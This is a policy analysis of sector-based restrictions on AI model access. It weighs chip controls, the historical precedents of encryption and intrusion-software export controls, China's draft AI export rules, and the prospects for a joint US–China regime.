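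Chip controls have not kept anyone from using a capable open-weight model, which needs only one to three servers. To apply the controls to sectors, a government would have to license domestic purchases and rentals of single servers. This would burden every business that uses AI chips, whatever it uses them for, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security could not inspect a thousandth of those businesses with its present staff.

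Prosecutors describe evasion through front companies, false papers and dummy equipment, and better tracking could make these methods harder to use. It would not prevent companies from avoiding the controls legally, as they have done by designing chips just below the limit, renting chips abroad until the rule was extended to cover it, and buying from chipmakers in their own country. A domestic firm in an excluded sector would have an easier time than any of these buyers, because the few chips it needs are already on sale to everyone.

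## Foreign suppliers and cooperation between governments

A government can enforce a sector-based restriction only against companies it can reach. If an excluded firm can get an equivalent model from another country, a domestic supplier loses a customer and the firm still gets the capability. Export-control officials call the supply of such equivalents "foreign availability". A government can respond by keeping the foreign product out or by persuading the other government to adopt the same rule. In the 1990s, the United States tried to persuade other governments to adopt its rules on encryption, and in 2026 its officials discussed ways to discourage the use of Chinese models.

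### The 1999 survey of foreign encryption

In the late 1990s the Commerce Department accepted that foreign companies sold encryption but maintained that American products were generally better. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, surveyed foreign products by posting requests on specialist mailing lists, going through buyers' guides and searching the web. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey found in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. Hoffman and colleagues judged the average quality of the foreign products comparable to that of American ones.

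At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than 56-bit DES, and a determined buyer needed only one. The count doesn't show how many people bought them, and most foreign web users still had the export version of an American browser.

The survey reprints a 1998 report by a presidential advisory committee that has better evidence of lost business. Brokat, the German firm that had entered the banking market with its stronger encryption, had half the European market for internet banking software by September 1998. That was more than a year after Washington began making exceptions for banks. Encryption brought in 10% or less of Brokat's revenue. The restriction on encryption had helped the company sell its other products and services, and the exceptions came too late to win those customers back.

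Congress heard the survey's findings on 10 June 1999. The administration announced a general relaxation of controls on 16 September and issued the rules the following January, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). CSPRI's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, a page from the George Washington University institute that hosts the report, says the survey "arguably" led to the changes. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that wanted looser controls, had paid for part of the work. The government was also facing lawsuits and pressure from industry, so the survey was probably one influence among several.

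### The Wassenaar Arrangement

American officials tried to make encryption less available from foreign suppliers by getting other governments to control it too. They worked through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1995 and covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" goods). It had 42 member states at the end of 2017, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

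The Arrangement's members agree by consensus on a list of goods to control, so any one of them can block an addition. Each member then puts the list into its own law and decides licence applications itself. Members report some refusals to each other, but a member may approve a sale that another has refused. The Arrangement has no inspectors and no penalties.

Consensus gets much harder as a group grows. If each government independently had a 98% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 87% with seven governments and about 44% with 41. Real governments bargain and follow each other's lead, so their decisions are not independent, but a single member can still block a proposal. Russia is a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2024 the United States and several allies adopted new controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment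 outside the Arrangement.

The Arrangement also leaves out important suppliers. Israel, India and Mexico did not belong in 1999, and Israel was one of the eight largest sources of encryption products in the survey. China has never been a member. Even among members, Washington got little support for its preferred policy, key recovery. EPIC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), an international survey by a privacy group, found little backing for it abroad.

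### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Arrangement's attempt to control hacking tools is the closest precedent for an agreement on AI models that can hack. The Arab Spring uprisings had revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance products, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. In December 2013 the members agreed to control "intrusion software". SecurityWeek reported that they wanted to make business harder for companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments.

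The members defined intrusion software as code that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections to take data or run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate this code, and the technology for developing it. They left the code itself uncontrolled because researchers need to send each other samples of malicious software.

Security researchers objected to the control on technology. An explanation of how to exploit a flaw helps attackers develop intrusion software, but software companies also need it to repair their products. An early analysis in Just Security had already raised the question of whether a clause intended for weaponised code would also restrict knowledge of flaws. When BIS proposed to adopt the control in May 2015, the public sent what Learn Export Compliance calls a "deluge" of comments. Some described an American researcher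 who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software and can't immediately pass on the details.

The United States put its rule on hold. Every other member had already adopted the control, according to an opinion piece in The Hill, so researchers in different countries worked under different rules for the same activity. In December 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, but SecurityWeek reported that people in the industry still found the wording too broad. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

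The control gave governments a reason to examine spyware exports but did not specify which ones to refuse. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and withdrew it the next year. Israel, which is not a member but applies similar lists, approved exports by NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware later turned up on journalists' phones. Under an agreement of this kind, each government decides which customers to exclude.

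Such a control would be even harder to write for AI models, because spyware has one purpose, whereas a capable model can explain, repair or exploit a flaw depending on the request. The delay matters even more, because a closed model's lead lasts only months and the United States took eight years to carry out an agreement it had already accepted.

### Beijing's plans for its own models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing can greatly influence how long an American restriction could work. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models, both closed and open. Officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. They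 also discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law.

A group of Chinese legal experts suggested a three-tier scheme in May. Developers of basic open tools would make a simple filing, more advanced tools would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. Chinese companies reportedly warned regulators against tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

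The draft that two ministries published on 16 October is much milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The banned technologies include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and the restricted ones include AI that helps find software flaws, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

| How a foreign customer gets a Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
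|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Downloads weights that a company publishes later | Automatic licence for the company if the model contains listed technology |
| Uses a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Uses the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Has a restricted model installed on its own machines abroad | Licence required |

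An American firm excluded by a sector-based restriction could therefore still use a Chinese model over the internet or download one. But the draft would give Chinese officials a record of what companies publish and a permit they could later refuse. An interim rule already requires companies to register certain transfers and name the recipient, country and intended use, according to the announcement in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that both companies have registered and may publish models and license them abroad.

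The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final list by early December. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights during the consultation, so the interim rule did not stop the release that did the most to reduce the American lead.

### Washington's options against Chinese models

American officials have discussed several measures and adopted few. On 21 July, SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that Bessent had threatened sanctions over distillation. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, officials were also considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases.

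That report claims that listing a laboratory would effectively block Americans from its technology. But the list restricts what Americans may send to a company, and someone who downloads a file sends almost nothing. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2 in June. Even so, GLM-5.2 spread faster than any other model that the American web platform Vercel tracked in 2026, according to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). Listing more companies would probably deter some cautious corporate lawyers, but Z.ai's case suggests that developers would keep using the models.

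American industry campaigned against a ban. On 24 July, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter hosted by Microsoft (2026). Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the signatories acknowledged the risks of open weights but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reported that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Anthropic had not signed by late July, according to Huxiu.

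Some signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, because Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents them out. Small companies may have the most to lose. In a separate letter, 179 start-ups said that nearly half of the start-ups in a survey had built products directly on Chinese open weights and that a full ban would put many out of business. The survey figure comes from the trade group behind the letter, but any ban would force such companies to rebuild their products.

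By November the administration was considering a much weaker measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, though it says most of its AI runs on American models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Reuters also reported that the US government had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Disclosure might embarrass a company with a well-known brand, but it would not stop an excluded firm from using a Chinese model.

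### Countries that lost access to American models

Allied governments had little warning of the June order against Anthropic and little influence over when it ended. On 8 July, a week after Fable returned, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic had earlier given foreign partners access too. A foreign electricity company that had passed Anthropic's checks therefore had to wait longer than a similar American one.

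The Canadian prime minister has warned about relying on particular models, but countries that build their own often start from somebody else's weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their method, 23 built at least partly on existing open weights. Governments started these projects for many reasons, so the index doesn't measure their reaction to June, but it does indicate where a country cut off from American models might turn.

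For now, the foreign supplier is usually Chinese. The European think tank CFG notes that DeepSeek and Qwen dominate worldwide use of open-weight models, and it warns that adopting them uncritically replaces one dependency with another.

### Does denial preserve the lead or shorten it?

Supporters of denial argue that a sector-based restriction works only while the United States has models that others can't match, so it should protect that lead. Their best evidence is China's shortage of advanced chips. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says US chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

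Opponents argue that denying customers access sends them to suppliers outside American rules. An essay in Just Security says controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads, because developers in many countries now adapt and improve published models. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that measures the use of many companies' models, were Chinese. Brokat's success with German banks is an older example of customers turning to a supplier outside American rules.

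The evidence that customers switch because they are denied access is weaker than it looks. Reuters attributes the popularity of Chinese models among American companies to low prices and adequate performance, and those companies were free to buy American models. The June order ended too soon to separate its effect from that of price. This is still a problem for sector-based restrictions, because if firms with full access to American models already choose Chinese ones, firms without access will surely do so too.

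The two sides are partly discussing different policies. Withholding chips makes it harder for foreign companies to build an equivalent model, while withholding models gives those companies' customers a reason to want one. A government could sensibly withhold chips without withholding models. A sector-based restriction withholds models from some of the government's own citizens as well.

If China also kept its best models at home, foreign availability would fall and American restrictions would last longer, because the best American open models lag further behind the frontier than Chinese ones do. Countries that train no frontier models would lose most, since both the United States and China would be shutting them out.

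### What a joint regime would need

Governments would first have to agree on which models to restrict. The European Union uses training compute, the United States uses a classified test, and China's proposed export controls focus on top-ranked models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A model could meet one government's criterion but not the others'. Officials could probably reconcile these approaches with a common set of tests, but they would have to share test questions that they now keep secret from each other.

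Governments would also need a common list of sectors. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive covers 18 sectors, including space and research, neither of which is a separate sector on the American list of 16. The American list includes hotels and shopping centres, which the EU list does not. Unless governments settled such differences, a research institute might qualify for access in France but not in the United States.

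Mutual recognition would let a hospital approved in France use an American model without a second application. BIS already does something similar for certain quantum and chipmaking items, which companies may send without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. However, the most lenient member could set the standard for all. If one government approved applicants without checking them, an excluded American firm could gain access through a subsidiary there. Members would therefore need the right to reject each other's approvals and would have to share the names of organisations whose access they had withdrawn.

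Verification between states is the hardest part, and how hard depends on the promise.

- A promise not to publish weights is fairly easy to check, because publication is public. An anonymous leak would be harder to attribute, and a government could pretend that a deliberate release was a leak.
- A promise to serve only approved sectors is harder. Inspectors would need the provider's customer records, which are commercially valuable and may name military users. Governments could also send test applications from firms that should not qualify, but a provider that spotted them could refuse the testers and serve everyone else.
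- A promise not to train models above a certain size falls in between. A large data centre is hard to hide, but inspectors outside it can't easily tell what its chips are computing.

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to anything like this. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. The channel would help each government warn the other about an attack or an AI system that is out of control, but it does not let either inspect the other's companies.

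The Chinese and American governments have stated similar fears. China's commerce ministry said in October that criminals or other non-state groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and American officials said much the same about Mythos. Both governments might therefore be interested in an agreement to delay publishing the weights of models with dangerous hacking abilities, which is also the easiest promise to check. The American government would have more trouble keeping it than China's would, because a court might find that Americans have a constitutional right to publish weights.

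### Whom joint controls have kept out

The Wassenaar members' encryption controls may have delayed ordinary buyers, but a determined buyer could choose among at least 167 strong foreign products, some from countries outside the Arrangement. The United States relaxed its controls 13 months after the members renewed their agreement in December 1998. The control on intrusion software blocked customers for as long as individual governments chose to refuse them. It burdened researchers' work for four years before the members exempted most of it. Spyware companies could evade the control by exporting from a country that granted licences more readily.

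No joint control on access to AI models exists, so an American sector-based restriction would exclude users from equivalent Chinese models only if China stopped supplying them. If the two governments agreed to delay publishing model weights, the restriction could last as long as both kept the agreement and no third country caught up. Little of the burden would fall on the permitted users and most on countries and small firms that now rely on open weights, which could evade the agreement by continuing to use models they have already downloaded.
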